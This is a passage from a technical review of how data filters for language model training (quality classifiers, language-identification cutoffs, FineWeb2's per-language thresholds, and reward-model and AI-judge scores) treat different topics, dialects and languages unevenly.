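Gururangan and colleagues found clearer evidence of a score offset in 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The filter's scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the grades examiners had given the essays. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for the examiners' grades.

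The filter also failed to separate reliable from unreliable news. The researchers scored 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated highly factual and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings, and found no significant difference in scores. An article spreading misinformation about COVID-19 scored 0.98. The ratings applied to whole outlets, so some articles from unreliable outlets may have been accurate, but with this many articles the researchers would probably have detected a large difference.

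Poetry and drama that had won a Pulitzer Prize tended to score lower than prize-winning fiction and nonfiction. They even scored lower than fan fiction. OpenAI built its filter to sort ordinary web pages, many of which are spam or boilerplate, so low scores for good plays are weak evidence of how well it did that job. But they do show that a text can score low simply because it belongs to a different genre from most of the reference text.

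### Websites whose owners describe themselves

Lucy and colleagues studied a broader sample of the web than school newspapers. They collected the "about" pages on which website owners describe themselves from 10.3 million English-language sites in Common Crawl, and grouped the sites by vocabulary into 50 topics. One classifier separated individuals from organisations, and another identified the roles that individuals gave themselves, in phrases such as "I am a designer". Software matched place names to countries, and was right for 91% of the sites in a hand-checked sample. The researchers then ran the filters on another page chosen at random from each site.

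They compared ten filters used for models and datasets released between about 2020 and 2023. Four were classifiers of the GPT-3 type with different reference texts. A fifth measured perplexity, or how poorly a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts a page. The sixth applied the rules DeepMind used for its Gopher model, which cover length, repetition, symbols and common English words. The other four were language identifiers that check whether a page is in English. For the filters that give scores, the researchers removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, or somewhat less where many pages tied.

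| Filter | Share of all pages removed | Topic removed most | Role removed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 replica (Wikipedia, OpenWebText, Books3) | 10% | Homes, 21% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | Real estate, 20% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | 10% | Blogs, 21% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia classifier | 10% | Cleaning and repairs, 22% | Wedding planner, 21% |
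| Wikipedia perplexity | 10% | Women's fashion, 24% | Jewelry designer, 17% |
| Gopher rules | 28% | Women's fashion, 47% | Jewelry designer, 42% |
| fastText (language) | 10% | Women's fashion, 21% | Lighting designer, 19% |
| CLD2 (language) | 5% | Industrial equipment, 13% | Laureate, 13% |
| CLD3 (language) | 10% | Women's fashion, 19% | Lighting designer, 24% |
| langdetect (language) | 9% | Online shops, 11% | Production designer, 11% |

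Some of these losses probably reflect real differences in usefulness. When the researchers read pages from heavily filtered topics such as fashion, they found lists of product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. Such pages contain little for a text model to learn from.

The choice of reference text also clearly affected which pages were kept. In a stricter test that kept only the top tenth of pages, the GPT-3 replica kept 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites, and the Reddit-based classifier kept 43% of pages from game developers' sites. The method mattered too. The Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia perplexity filter used nearly the same reference text, but their rankings of the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38.

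Social status was only weakly related to the filters' scores. The researchers had predicted that organisations would score higher than individuals, because organisations can afford editors, but the strict test with the GPT-3 replica kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. More prestigious occupations scored higher on all five model-based quality filters, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.23. The researchers found no reliable relationship between scores and a country's wealth. With length and other features held constant, the GPT-3 replica's scores differed by up to one standard deviation between topics and by less than a tenth of that between continents.

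The language identifiers' removal rates varied more by region. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained a second language, and others were in English but full of local names that the software misidentified.

### Sixteen filters and African American Language

The AboutMe study avoided race because people seldom state it on their websites. Deas and colleagues instead used dialect labels to compare how 16 filters scored African American Language and White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. One filter was a language identifier and one a toxicity classifier. The other 14 measured quality:

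- Seven classifiers compared pages with reference text. Their sources included Wikipedia, books, pages linked from Reddit, and a set of chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations.
- One filter used perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia.
- Six relied on a language model's judgment. These were AskLLM, four QuRating criteria and the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which learned from a language model's ratings of how educational pages are.

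The first test used RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection of Common Crawl pages. Deas and colleagues took pages that the tweet-trained dialect model had labelled African American Language with a probability of at least 0.8, and an equal number labelled White Mainstream English at the same threshold. They put the filters' scores on a common scale, where higher meant more likely to keep the page, and compared the averages. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language identifier and the toxicity classifier, gave the White Mainstream English pages a higher average score.

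Three filters showed the opposite pattern. Deas and colleagues name two of them, both classifiers that use Wikipedia as their reference text. They do not explain the pattern, but music may be part of the reason. The native speakers' check of C4 showed that many pages the dialect model labels African American Language are lists of search terms or musicians' names. Lucy and colleagues found that their Wikipedia classifier gave high scores to pages about music, so pages full of musicians' names may resemble Wikipedia for reasons unrelated to dialect.

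The same weakness affects the finding that 13 filters favoured White Mainstream English, because some of them may have given low scores to keyword lists rather than to the dialect. The pages labelled African American Language were also about a third shorter on average. Longer articles scored higher in the school newspaper study, so length may explain part of the gap here too.

The comparison of averages involved no cutoffs, so it does not show how much text a filter would keep. Counts from finished datasets suggest how large the effect can be. Deas and colleagues found that the dialect model labelled about 0.03% of pages in a sample of FineWeb, a large web corpus, as African American Language. In FineWeb-Edu, the subset of FineWeb that scored well on the educational classifier, the share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth as large. But many of the removed pages may have been lyrics or keyword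 lists, which an educational filter would remove in any dialect.

The second test compared three kinds of African American Language: 11,787 passages from recorded conversations, 10,000 hip hop songs and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. This test included no White Mainstream English, so it shows only that genre affects the scores. The same filters might also rank mainstream conversations above mainstream song lyrics. High scores for conversations also do little to increase the amount of everyday African American Language in training data, because few transcripts of such conversations are online.

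### Whether lower scores lead to worse service

None of these three studies trained a language model on the filtered text, and neither did Stranisci and colleagues in their 2026 audit of toxicity filters. The studies show which text a filter would remove, but not how removing it changes a model. Later writers sometimes assume that effect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), for example, cites the finding that African American Language is scarce in pretraining data and describes models' poor handling of dialect as a "direct result".

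There is good evidence that models handle non-standard dialects worse than standard ones. Ziems and colleagues cite studies that found lower performance for speakers of these dialects in translation, question answering and conversation. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on Gopher, measured perplexity on tweets that a dialect model had sorted into African American and White varieties. Models of every size predicted the African American tweets less well. Larger models improved on both kinds at about the same rate, so the gap did not close.

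These findings do not show that filtering is the cause. DeepMind did not compare its models with ones trained on unfiltered text, and tweets with more varied spelling might be harder to predict even if the training data included plenty of them. African American Language is also rare in lightly filtered text, at 0.18% of pages in the RedPajama-v2 sample by the dialect model's count. Training after pretraining can also matter. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes earlier research in which models trained with human feedback portrayed Black people positively when race was explicit, but made negative associations when the only cue was dialect.

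To test the claim directly, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the filter, give both the same alignment training, and compare them on requests from speakers of the dialect. They would also need to define good service. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English, so a model might serve these users well by understanding their dialect without writing in it.

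### The case from benchmark scores

Developers use quality classifiers because models trained on the selected data usually score higher on benchmarks. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Organize the Web* by training one-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens each. All the data came from the same collection of English web pages, which had already been filtered with simple rules and had duplicates removed. One model was trained on a random selection of pages, and others were trained on the pages that scored highest on FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-fasttext, the classifier trained mostly on chatbot conversations. The average in the table covers nine benchmarks, and the last two rows show the results when the researchers also controlled the mix of subjects and formats.

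| Selection | Average accuracy | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 51.6% | 30.3% | 57.5% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 34.3% | 56.0% |
| DCLM-fasttext | 55.1% | 33.4% | 59.0% |
| FineWeb-Edu with a controlled mix | 56.2% | 34.2% | 62.5% |
| DCLM-fasttext with a controlled mix | 56.1% | 33.8% | 63.1% |

Both classifiers raised the average score, which is a strong reason to use one, but FineWeb-Edu lowered accuracy on HellaSwag. Wettig and colleagues looked for the best mix of subjects for each benchmark. The mix for MMLU had much more science and technology, while the mix for HellaSwag had more pages on hobbies, home life, fashion and beauty. Some of the older filters in the AboutMe study removed fashion and home pages at the highest rates. A filter can therefore raise the average score while removing text that helps with some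 everyday tasks.

Part of the gain may also come from leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes an experiment that placed benchmark questions among ordinary documents. The DCLM classifier ranked the questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make each question about 20 times as common in the training data. The Gaperon developers' classifier did not do this, so the effect depends on how developers train the classifier. Stricter filtering can also make models worse at downstream tasks, as aggressive use of the GPT-3 type of filter did in a 2021 experiment cited by Gururangan and colleagues.

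*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) confirms that quality classifiers reliably improve benchmark results, but finds that the improvement comes largely from removing pages that resemble the bulk of low-quality text, not from making the data more like the reference text. In some cases, models trained on filtered web pages outperformed models trained on the reference text. These results weaken the case for removing good writing just because it differs from Wikipedia.

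Benchmark scores can also fail to reveal that a filter harms some groups. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a filter could remove all of it without lowering a score. *FineVision* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Pouget and colleagues that trained models on images and captions. It reports that keeping only English captions raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but reduced performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups. That filter selected by language, so the study does not show how large the loss from a quality classifier would be.

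### Selecting within each topic

Wettig and colleagues' controlled mix can also correct for offsets between topics. They first decided how much text to take from each combination of subject and format, then took the highest-scoring pages within each, so the cutoff varied between combinations. Average accuracy rose by 2 percentage points with FineWeb-Edu and 1 point with DCLM-fasttext.

According to Ettinger and colleagues, the Olmo 3 developers also rank pages within topics. They discard the lowest-scoring 40% in each topic and repeat the best remaining pages up to seven times. Simple filtering rules can also need to differ by subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the standard Gopher-style rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each subject from its developers' selected web pages on science, code and mathematics, or about 1.8 trillion tokens in total. The developers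 had already chosen these pages as valuable, so they filtered each subject separately.

This correction gives no extra weight to subjects or communities that MMLU and HellaSwag leave out, because Wettig and colleagues chose their mix to improve results on those benchmarks. It also doesn't remove differences of style within a topic. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar classifiers rose more. With a cutoff of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of pages changed from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. In a further test with FineWeb-Edu, scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

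The rewriting may have made some pages clearer, which could justify part of the increase. The model may also have changed some information by mistake. But the experiment comes closer than the earlier studies to separating style from content. Researchers could adapt it to dialect by asking people who speak both African American Language and White Mainstream English to write the same passages in each.

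## FineWeb2: setting thresholds language by language

Developers must identify the language of each page before they can filter multilingual web text for quality. Language identification software gives each page a language label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and developers discard pages that score below a threshold. Two widely used pretraining corpora each applied a single threshold to every language. mC4, the multilingual version of C4, used 0.7, and CC-100 used 0.5.

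*FineWeb2*, a pretraining corpus from 2025, uses separate filtering cutoffs for each language. It contains 20 terabytes of text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, divided among 1,868 language-script pairs. Nobody could tune filters by hand for so many languages, so the developers calculated the cutoffs from statistics of each language's own text.

### Confidence cutoffs for language identification

Common language identifiers compare the letter sequences on a page with those typical of each language. Pages in a language with a close relative can get low confidence scores even when they are well written and correctly labelled (a score offset). Low confidence can also mean that the label is wrong or that the page is mostly menus and broken text. Lowering the cutoff keeps more good pages when the low scores come from an offset, but otherwise it admits mislabelled or low-quality pages.

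The developers tested confidence cutoffs for GlotLID, a language identifier that covers about 1,880 languages, by training models in nine test languages. Each model had 1.46 billion parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens in one language. Models for the same language differed only in the cutoff used to filter their training data. The table shows which cutoffs led to the best benchmark scores and the cutoff that the developers' formula later produced. Where a cutoff fell between two tested values, the table gives the share of data removed as a range.

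| Language | Removed at a cutoff of 0.7 | Best-scoring cutoffs | Formula's cutoff | Removed at the formula's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3% | 0.88–0.90 | 0.88 | about 5% |
| Chinese | 15–20% | 0.90–0.94 | 0.74 | 15–20% |
| French | 5–10% | 0.75–0.93 | 0.82 | 12–15% |
| Hindi | 20–25% | 0.48–0.56 | 0.68 | 20–25% |
| Russian | under 3% | 0.80 and above | 0.90 | 3–5% |
| Swahili | 70% or more | 0.19–0.54 | 0.30 | 64% |
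| Telugu | 25% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Thai | under 3% | 0.90–0.96 | 0.90 | 3.5% |
| Turkish | 5% | 0.87 and above | 0.88 | 10–14% |

A confidence cutoff of 0.7 removes 3% of the Arabic pages, a quarter of the Telugu pages and at least 70% of the Swahili pages. These figures cannot be applied to mC4 and CC-100, which used other language identifiers, because a confidence of 0.7 may not mean the same thing for different identifiers.

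Arabic and Russian did best with confidence cutoffs above 0.8, while the developers put the best cutoff for Swahili at around 0.3. That cutoff still removed 64% of the pages labelled Swahili, and it raised the benchmark score from 8.8 without a cutoff to 10.9, on a scale where random guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100. A cutoff of 0.544 removed 70% of the pages and gave the highest score, 11.6. Much of the low-confidence text was evidently of little use for learning Swahili, and a cutoff of 0.5 might have worked as well as 0.3.

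Small score differences between cutoffs mean little because the developers trained only one model for each cutoff. In Turkish, raising the cutoff from 0.704 to 0.724 removed a further 1.1% of the pages and lowered the score from 10.3 to 9.3. Raising it to 0.75 removed another 0.5% and brought the score back to 10.2. Such small changes to the data are unlikely to have moved the score by about a point each time, so chance probably affected some of the "best" ranges. In Thai, the best cutoff beat no cutoff by only 0.1 points.

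### The formula

The developers could not repeat this experiment for more than a thousand languages, so they looked for a formula that came close to the best cutoffs:

cutoff = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}.

The median and standard deviation are calculated from the confidence scores of all pages labeled as that language. The max and min keep the cutoff between 0.3 and 0.9.

In Hindi, a cutoff of 0.862 removed half of the pages, so the median confidence was about 0.862. The formula, which subtracts one standard deviation from the median, gave 0.683, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.179. Because 0.683 lies between the two limits, it became the cutoff. In Swahili, a cutoff of 0.186 removed half of the pages, so the formula gave a result below the lower limit of 0.3, and 0.3 became the cutoff. Without that limit, the formula would have kept more than half of the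 text labelled Swahili. The upper limit set the cutoff for Russian and Thai.

The formula is a form of per-group calibration, but unlike with a quantile threshold, the share of pages it removes varies by language, from about 3% to 64%. If confidence scores were normally distributed, subtracting one standard deviation would remove about 16% of the pages in every language, but the real distributions have very different shapes. In Arabic, for example, 90% of pages score above 0.968 and a few score far lower.

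The formula's cutoff lies inside the best range, or within 0.002 of it, for every one of the nine languages except Chinese and Hindi. The developers chose the formula after seeing these results, so this is not an independent test. In Hindi, models trained with the nearest cutoffs tested, 0.669 and 0.714, scored 9.3 and 9.5, while a model trained without a cutoff scored 9.7. The formula therefore discards at least a fifth of the Hindi pages for no measurable benefit.

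### Five ways of setting quality cutoffs

After identifying languages and removing duplicates, the developers filtered the text with rules from two English-language projects, FineWeb and Gopher. One rule, for example, limits the average length of the words on a page. A limit chosen for English is too strict for German, which has longer words, and too loose for Chinese. *FineWeb2* compares five ways of adapting such a cutoff:

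- English uses the English value unchanged.
- MeanStd places the cutoff as many standard deviations from the language's mean as the English cutoff is from the English mean.
- Quantile removes the same fraction of the language's text as the English cutoff removes of English text.
- 10Tail removes exactly 10% of the language's text.
- MedianRatio multiplies the English cutoff by the language's median and divides it by the English median.

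Suppose average word length is normally distributed, with a mean of 5 letters and a standard deviation of 1 in English, and a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in a second language. The English rule removes pages whose average exceeds 7 letters, which is 2.3% of English pages. The methods then give these results in the second language:

| Method | Cutoff (letters) | Pages removed |
|---|---|---|
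| English | 7.0 | 50% |
| MeanStd | 10.0 | 2.3% |
| Quantile | 10.0 | 2.3% |
| MedianRatio | 9.8 | 3.1% |
| 10Tail | 8.9 | 10% |

MeanStd and Quantile give the same result here only because both distributions have the same shape. If the second language had a long tail of pages with very long words, MeanStd could remove more of them than Quantile.

The developers calculated the cutoffs from two kinds of reference text, Common Crawl pages and Wikipedia articles. For languages without a Wikipedia, they used GlotLID's training text instead. The choice of reference text affects both Quantile and 10Tail. A 10Tail cutoff set on Wikipedia removes 10% of Wikipedia, but it can remove far more of the web. For FineWeb's rules, such cutoffs removed 40% of the data on average.

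The developers sorted the rules into three groups. They excluded any combination of method, reference text and group in which a single rule removed more than 75% of the text in some language, or in which the rules removed nothing. The English values failed this requirement in two of the three groups. For each remaining combination, the developers trained one model in each of the nine languages. Including unfiltered models for comparison, they trained 207 models, each on 29 billion tokens.

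| Rules | What they check | Best method | Average rank | Rank without the rules | Average share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb quality | Punctuation at line ends, number of lines | 10Tail on Wikipedia | 3.0 | 7.0 | 40% |
| Gopher quality | Word length, non-alphabetic words | Quantile on Wikipedia | 3.2 | 6.3 | 47% |
| Gopher repetition | Repeated lines and phrases | MeanStd on Common Crawl | 2.2 | 6.2 | 26% |

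An average rank of 1 would mean that a method came first out of seven or eight options in all nine languages. Filtering was clearly better than not filtering, but no single method was best everywhere. MeanStd on Common Crawl ranked best for the repetition rules but second worst for FineWeb's quality rules. The only direct comparison with English cutoffs was for the repetition rules, where those cutoffs had an average rank of 4.2. These averages may hide languages in which the winning method did badly.

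### Results against earlier corpora

Models trained on the finished FineWeb2 corpus outperformed models trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. Five of the 14 languages were not used to design the filters. Among those five, FineWeb2 had the highest average score in Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese, while the HPLT2 corpus led by 0.1 points in German and 2.1 points in Indonesian.

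Per-language thresholds cannot explain all of the improvement, because the corpora also differ in how they handle duplicates and which pages they repeat. In a separate test with 350 billion training tokens, the developers applied the adapted quality filters to text already sorted by language and deduplicated. The average score rose in each of six languages, with gains ranging from 0.9 points in Thai to 3.9 in French. The filters therefore help, but the test does not show how much worse a single set of cutoffs would have been.

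In some languages, a corpus with filters designed by hand, often by native speakers, still gave better results than FineWeb2. Using statistics to set the cutoffs for existing rules doesn't add the rules that a speaker of the language would have thought of.

For most languages, a better cutoff would make little difference because there is so little text to choose from. Only 474 of the 1,868 language-script pairs have more than 1,000 documents. In 1,320 pairs, or about 70%, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The language identifier may be partly responsible, because the Bible was the only clean text available to train it on for many languages, and it may therefore give scripture higher confidence scores than everyday writing. If so, scores differ between kinds of writing within a language, and a separate cutoff for each language cannot correct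 that.

### Percentiles for classifier scores

FineWeb2's quality rules count words, lines and repetitions. Later projects use classifiers to score the content of each page, and usually keep a fixed top percentage of pages. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach. Its system, JQL, has three language models rate web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trains a lightweight scorer to imitate each one. It covers 35 European languages.

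The three scorers largely agreed on which pages were better, with rank correlations above 0.87, but the one that imitated Google's Gemma model gave the highest scores, followed by those that imitated Mistral and Llama. A cutoff of 3 would therefore keep a different amount of text with each scorer, while a percentile cutoff would keep the same amount.

To test JQL, Ali and colleagues kept pages that all three scorers placed above the 60th percentile or, in a stricter version, the 70th. They trained two-billion-parameter models in 13 languages on these pages and compared them with models trained on text selected by FineWeb2's rules. The looser version kept 4.8% more text than FineWeb2 and improved final benchmark results by 4.6%. The stricter version kept 15.8% less text and improved them by 7.2%. JQL did not clearly improve results in Lithuanian or Ukrainian, but it matched FineWeb2 while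 keeping up to 23% more text in Lithuanian and up to 33% more in Ukrainian.

These results show that JQL selects useful pages, but not that percentiles beat absolute cutoffs, because JQL was compared with FineWeb2's rules and not with the same scorers under an absolute cutoff. The argument for percentiles also rests on differences between scorers, not between languages. Ali and colleagues had data that could reveal differences between languages, because they had machine-translated 511 human-rated English documents into all 35 languages. If a scorer gave the Finnish versions lower scores than the Spanish ones, the difference would suggest an offset or worse translations. But they evaluated the scorers with rank correlations within each language, which an offset would not change.

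Following earlier work on model-based selection, Sabolčec and colleagues kept the top 10% of pages in each language, but they also tried to reduce the offsets between languages in the classifier's scores. They translated about five million web pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with English classifiers, and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original pages. If a Polish page and a Thai page have equally good translations, the new classifier learns to give them the same score. The researchers instructed the translation model to preserve mistakes, because tidying up clumsy writing would inflate the scores.

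The scores matched closely only in the languages used for training, so selecting a fixed share of each language still guards against the remaining offset. But the benefit for large models was small. Eight-billion-parameter models averaged 0.529 on the benchmarks with FineWeb and FineWeb2's simpler filters, and 0.532 or 0.534 with the adapted classifiers. These models had trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the researchers introduced the selected data, which left less room for improvement.

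Keeping the top 10% of each language's pages in FineWeb2 would leave about 70 million pages in Russian, but 100 or fewer in each of nearly 1,400 language-script pairs. Developers can repeat the remaining pages during training, but this does not restore the content that the filter removed.

### The objection to equal retention

If languages differ in how much of their text is good, keeping the same share of each will be too lenient for some and too strict for others.

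Suppose a share *q* of a language's pages are good, the rule keeps a share *k* of all pages, and the scorer ranks every good page above every bad one. If *q* is smaller than *k*, the rule keeps all the good pages, but bad pages make up 1 − *q*/*k* of the result. If *q* is larger than *k*, the rule keeps only good pages but discards 1 − *k*/*q* of the language's good pages. When the rule keeps 10% of pages, a language with 2% good pages gets a corpus that is 80% bad pages, and a language with 40% good pages loses three quarters of its good pages.

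Figures as low as 2% do occur, because text labelled as a small language is often in another language entirely. *FineWeb2* explains this with a formula for precision, the share of pages with a language's label that are really in that language:

precision = (x × recall) / (x × recall + (1 − x) × FPR).

Here *x* is the language's true share of the web, recall is the share of its pages that the identifier finds, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of all other pages that wrongly receive its label. An identifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 98% for a language that makes up 5% of the web. For a language that makes up 0.001% of the web, its precision is only 0.9%, because the pages wrongly given that label far outnumber the real ones.

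Native speakers checked 2,000 documents from each of three FineWeb2 corpora. They found that 69% of the documents labelled Bavarian were in that language, compared with 2.1% for Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, and 1.75% for Moroccan Arabic. The developers then cleaned these corpora by keeping only documents that contained at least one word common in the language and rare elsewhere, or that had a web address suggesting the language. They applied the same step to roughly a third of the 1,900 languages they examined. The share of documents in the right language rose to 95% for Bavarian and 27% for Gilaki, but only to 4% for Moroccan Arabic. If a developer kept the top 10% of the cleaned Moroccan Arabic corpus, at most 41% of those documents could be in Moroccan Arabic. The real figure would probably be lower, because a quality classifier can give high scores to well-written pages in the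 wrong language.

Statistics from a language's own text can also be wrong. Language identification labelled about two terabytes of text as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana with around a million native speakers, but most of it was English and German. A rule requiring at least two common Dagbani words removed very little because the word list included common English words. The developers had built the list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, which contained untranslated English articles. With a list from a cleaned version of that Wikipedia, the rule removed more than 99% of the text, whereas a quantile threshold would have kept a fixed share of it.

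### Creole text among the discards

In *KréyoLID*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of error in an early release of FineWeb2's text in French-based creoles. The release included the pages the filters had discarded. The researchers searched the kept and discarded pages for words distinctive of each creole and passed any page that contained at least five different ones.

| Creole | Pages kept | Kept pages that passed | Pages discarded | Discarded pages that passed | Share of all passing pages that the filters kept |
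|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian | 224,400 | 222,800 | 4,466,700 | 351,000 | 39% |
| Lesser Antillean | 1,100 | 900 | 109,000 | 7,400 | 11% |
| Mauritian | 20,400 | 7,800 | 807,000 | 6,900 | 53% |
| Réunionese | 7,900 | 7,400 | 7,800 | 3,500 | 68% |

Adding the recovered pages increased the usable Lesser Antillean corpus from 900 pages to 8,300, and the Haitian corpus from 222,800 to 573,800. For Mauritian, the filters had been too lenient as well as too strict. More than 60% of the pages they kept failed the word test, and much of this text was repetitive and came from commercial websites.

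Keeping the same percentage of pages in each creole would not have solved the problem. Fewer than 2% of all pages labelled Mauritian, whether kept or discarded, passed the test, compared with 69% of those labelled Réunionese. If a developer had kept 30% of each, at least 94% of the Mauritian corpus would have been pages that fail the test, and the developer would have discarded at least 57% of the Réunionese pages that pass.

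The word test is an imperfect standard. On Wikipedia articles, it identified 79% of those in French Guianese Creole and wrongly passed 0.04% of those in French, but web text is messier. One of the researchers inspected the recovered pages. Most were in the right creole or a close relative, and a small portion were in unrelated languages such as Hiligaynon, from the Philippines. The test also doesn't measure whether a page is well written, so FineWeb2's quality rules may have been right to remove some of the recovered text.

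### Cutoffs based on known good examples

Developers can avoid assuming that data quality is equal across languages by collecting examples they know to be good in each language and setting the cutoff so that these pass. The share of data removed can then differ between languages. In *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*, Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) used this approach to select training audio.

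The researchers scored Greek recordings with UTMOS, a model that predicts how natural people would find a piece of speech. A cutoff of 3.0, which is common for studio-quality English, would have discarded 98.7% of the audio, including professional recordings from a standard benchmark. The researchers therefore scored several sets of recordings that they knew to be usable. The median was 2.72 for clean Greek read aloud and 1.83 for real Greek business meetings. They set the cutoff at 1.30, below the noisiest meeting speech they considered legitimate, and it removed 10.6% of the audio.

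Clean English read aloud had a median of 2.43, lower than the Greek equivalent, so language was not the main reason for the low scores. A cutoff of 3.0 would also have removed more than half of those English recordings. The cutoff came from studio recordings for speech synthesis and was unsuitable for ordinary speech in either language. Petrocheilos and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the model's English training data, but their medians do not isolate that effect.

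They used a formula to apply the same idea to another filter, which checks whether a transcript matches its audio. The cutoff for each language is 1.5 times the score below which 95% of its clean recordings fall. If the 95th percentile is 2.0 in one language and 3.0 in another, the cutoffs are 3.0 and 4.5. Adding more bad recordings to the collection doesn't change these cutoffs, but it would shift a percentile of the whole collection.

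FineWeb2 sets its Quantile and 10Tail cutoffs on Wikipedia, fixing how much of it a rule may reject. How much web text the rule rejects then depends on how far that text differs from Wikipedia. The approach fails if the reference text is contaminated, as in Dagbani, or represents only one kind of writing. A cutoff based on encyclopedia articles may reject good dialogue or poetry.

### Smaller datasets for alignment

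The text studies above concern pretraining, and their cutoffs may not carry over to alignment data. In FineWeb2's experiment, a confidence cutoff of about 0.75 removed 30% of the pages labelled Hindi. Most subsets of UPDESH, the instruction dataset for Indian languages, lost less than 2% to filters that included a similar cutoff. The two projects' confidence scores may not be comparable, but generated instructions also have a known intended language and lack the menus and broken text found on web pages. Using one language-identification threshold for all languages may therefore do less harm to generated instructions than to web pages.

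Percentile cutoffs are harder to set on small datasets. If developers set a cutoff to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of 10,000 examples, the share of new examples it removes will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of 10%. With 100 examples, the typical error is about 3 points. Scores from a reward model or AI judge may also be unreliable in a language with so little data. Native speakers could read every example in a dataset of that size.

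## Reward models and AI judges that score languages differently

Developers often select instruction and preference data with a score that estimates how good an answer is. The score may come from a reward model, which is trained on human choices between answers and gives each answer a single number. It may also come from an AI judge, a general language model that grades answers against a written rubric, often from 1 to 5.

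A developer who keeps every answer that scores above a cutoff is comparing answers to different requests, possibly in different languages. The developer can also generate several answers to one request and keep the best, or pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one as a preference comparison. These two methods compare only answers to the same request, as reward models learn to do in training.

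### Why a correct ranking does not fix the scale

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices between two options. It gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the human choices. If a reward model adds a constant *c* to every score in Ukrainian, the difference becomes (s_A + c) − (s_B + c), which still equals s_A − s_B. The model fits the Ukrainian choices exactly as well as before, so nothing in this training forces a score of 2 to mean the same thing in two languages.

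Suppose a reward model gives a good answer 2 and a poor one −1 in English, but scores everything 3 points higher in Ukrainian. The Ukrainian versions then score 5 and 2. The model ranks the answers correctly in both languages, but a cutoff of 0 keeps only the good answer in English and both answers in Ukrainian.

Developers usually test reward models by their pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. This test cannot detect a constant added to every score in one language, because the constant doesn't change which answer in a pair scores higher. A common multilingual version of the test is M-RewardBench (Gureja et al., 2024). It translates RewardBench, a set of English requests that each have a preferred and a rejected answer, into 22 other languages.

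High accuracy on M-RewardBench may also be a weak predictor of other aspects of alignment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained language models with 17 reward models and tested them on questions about particular cultures. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the language models' results, while their accuracy on a new benchmark of culturally specific requests explained more than 60%.

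### The same answers in 23 languages

Zhou and colleagues used M-RewardBench to compare the scores themselves. They had four AI judges and four reward models score the same 400 or so answers in each of 23 languages. The answers came equally from ordinary chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. They used only the rejected answers, partly because good answers often get top marks, which would hide differences between languages. The table shows average scores in nine of the languages. The reward models' scores are on a common scale, and only the differences between scores matter.

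| Language | AI judges (1 to 5) | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |

Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. For the reward models, the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl pages was −0.81. Indonesian is an exception, with less web text than most of the others but one of the lowest reward scores. Mostly the same languages scored highest and lowest across evaluators, but some pairs of evaluators had almost uncorrelated averages across the 23 languages. A correction calculated for one reward model may therefore be wrong for another.

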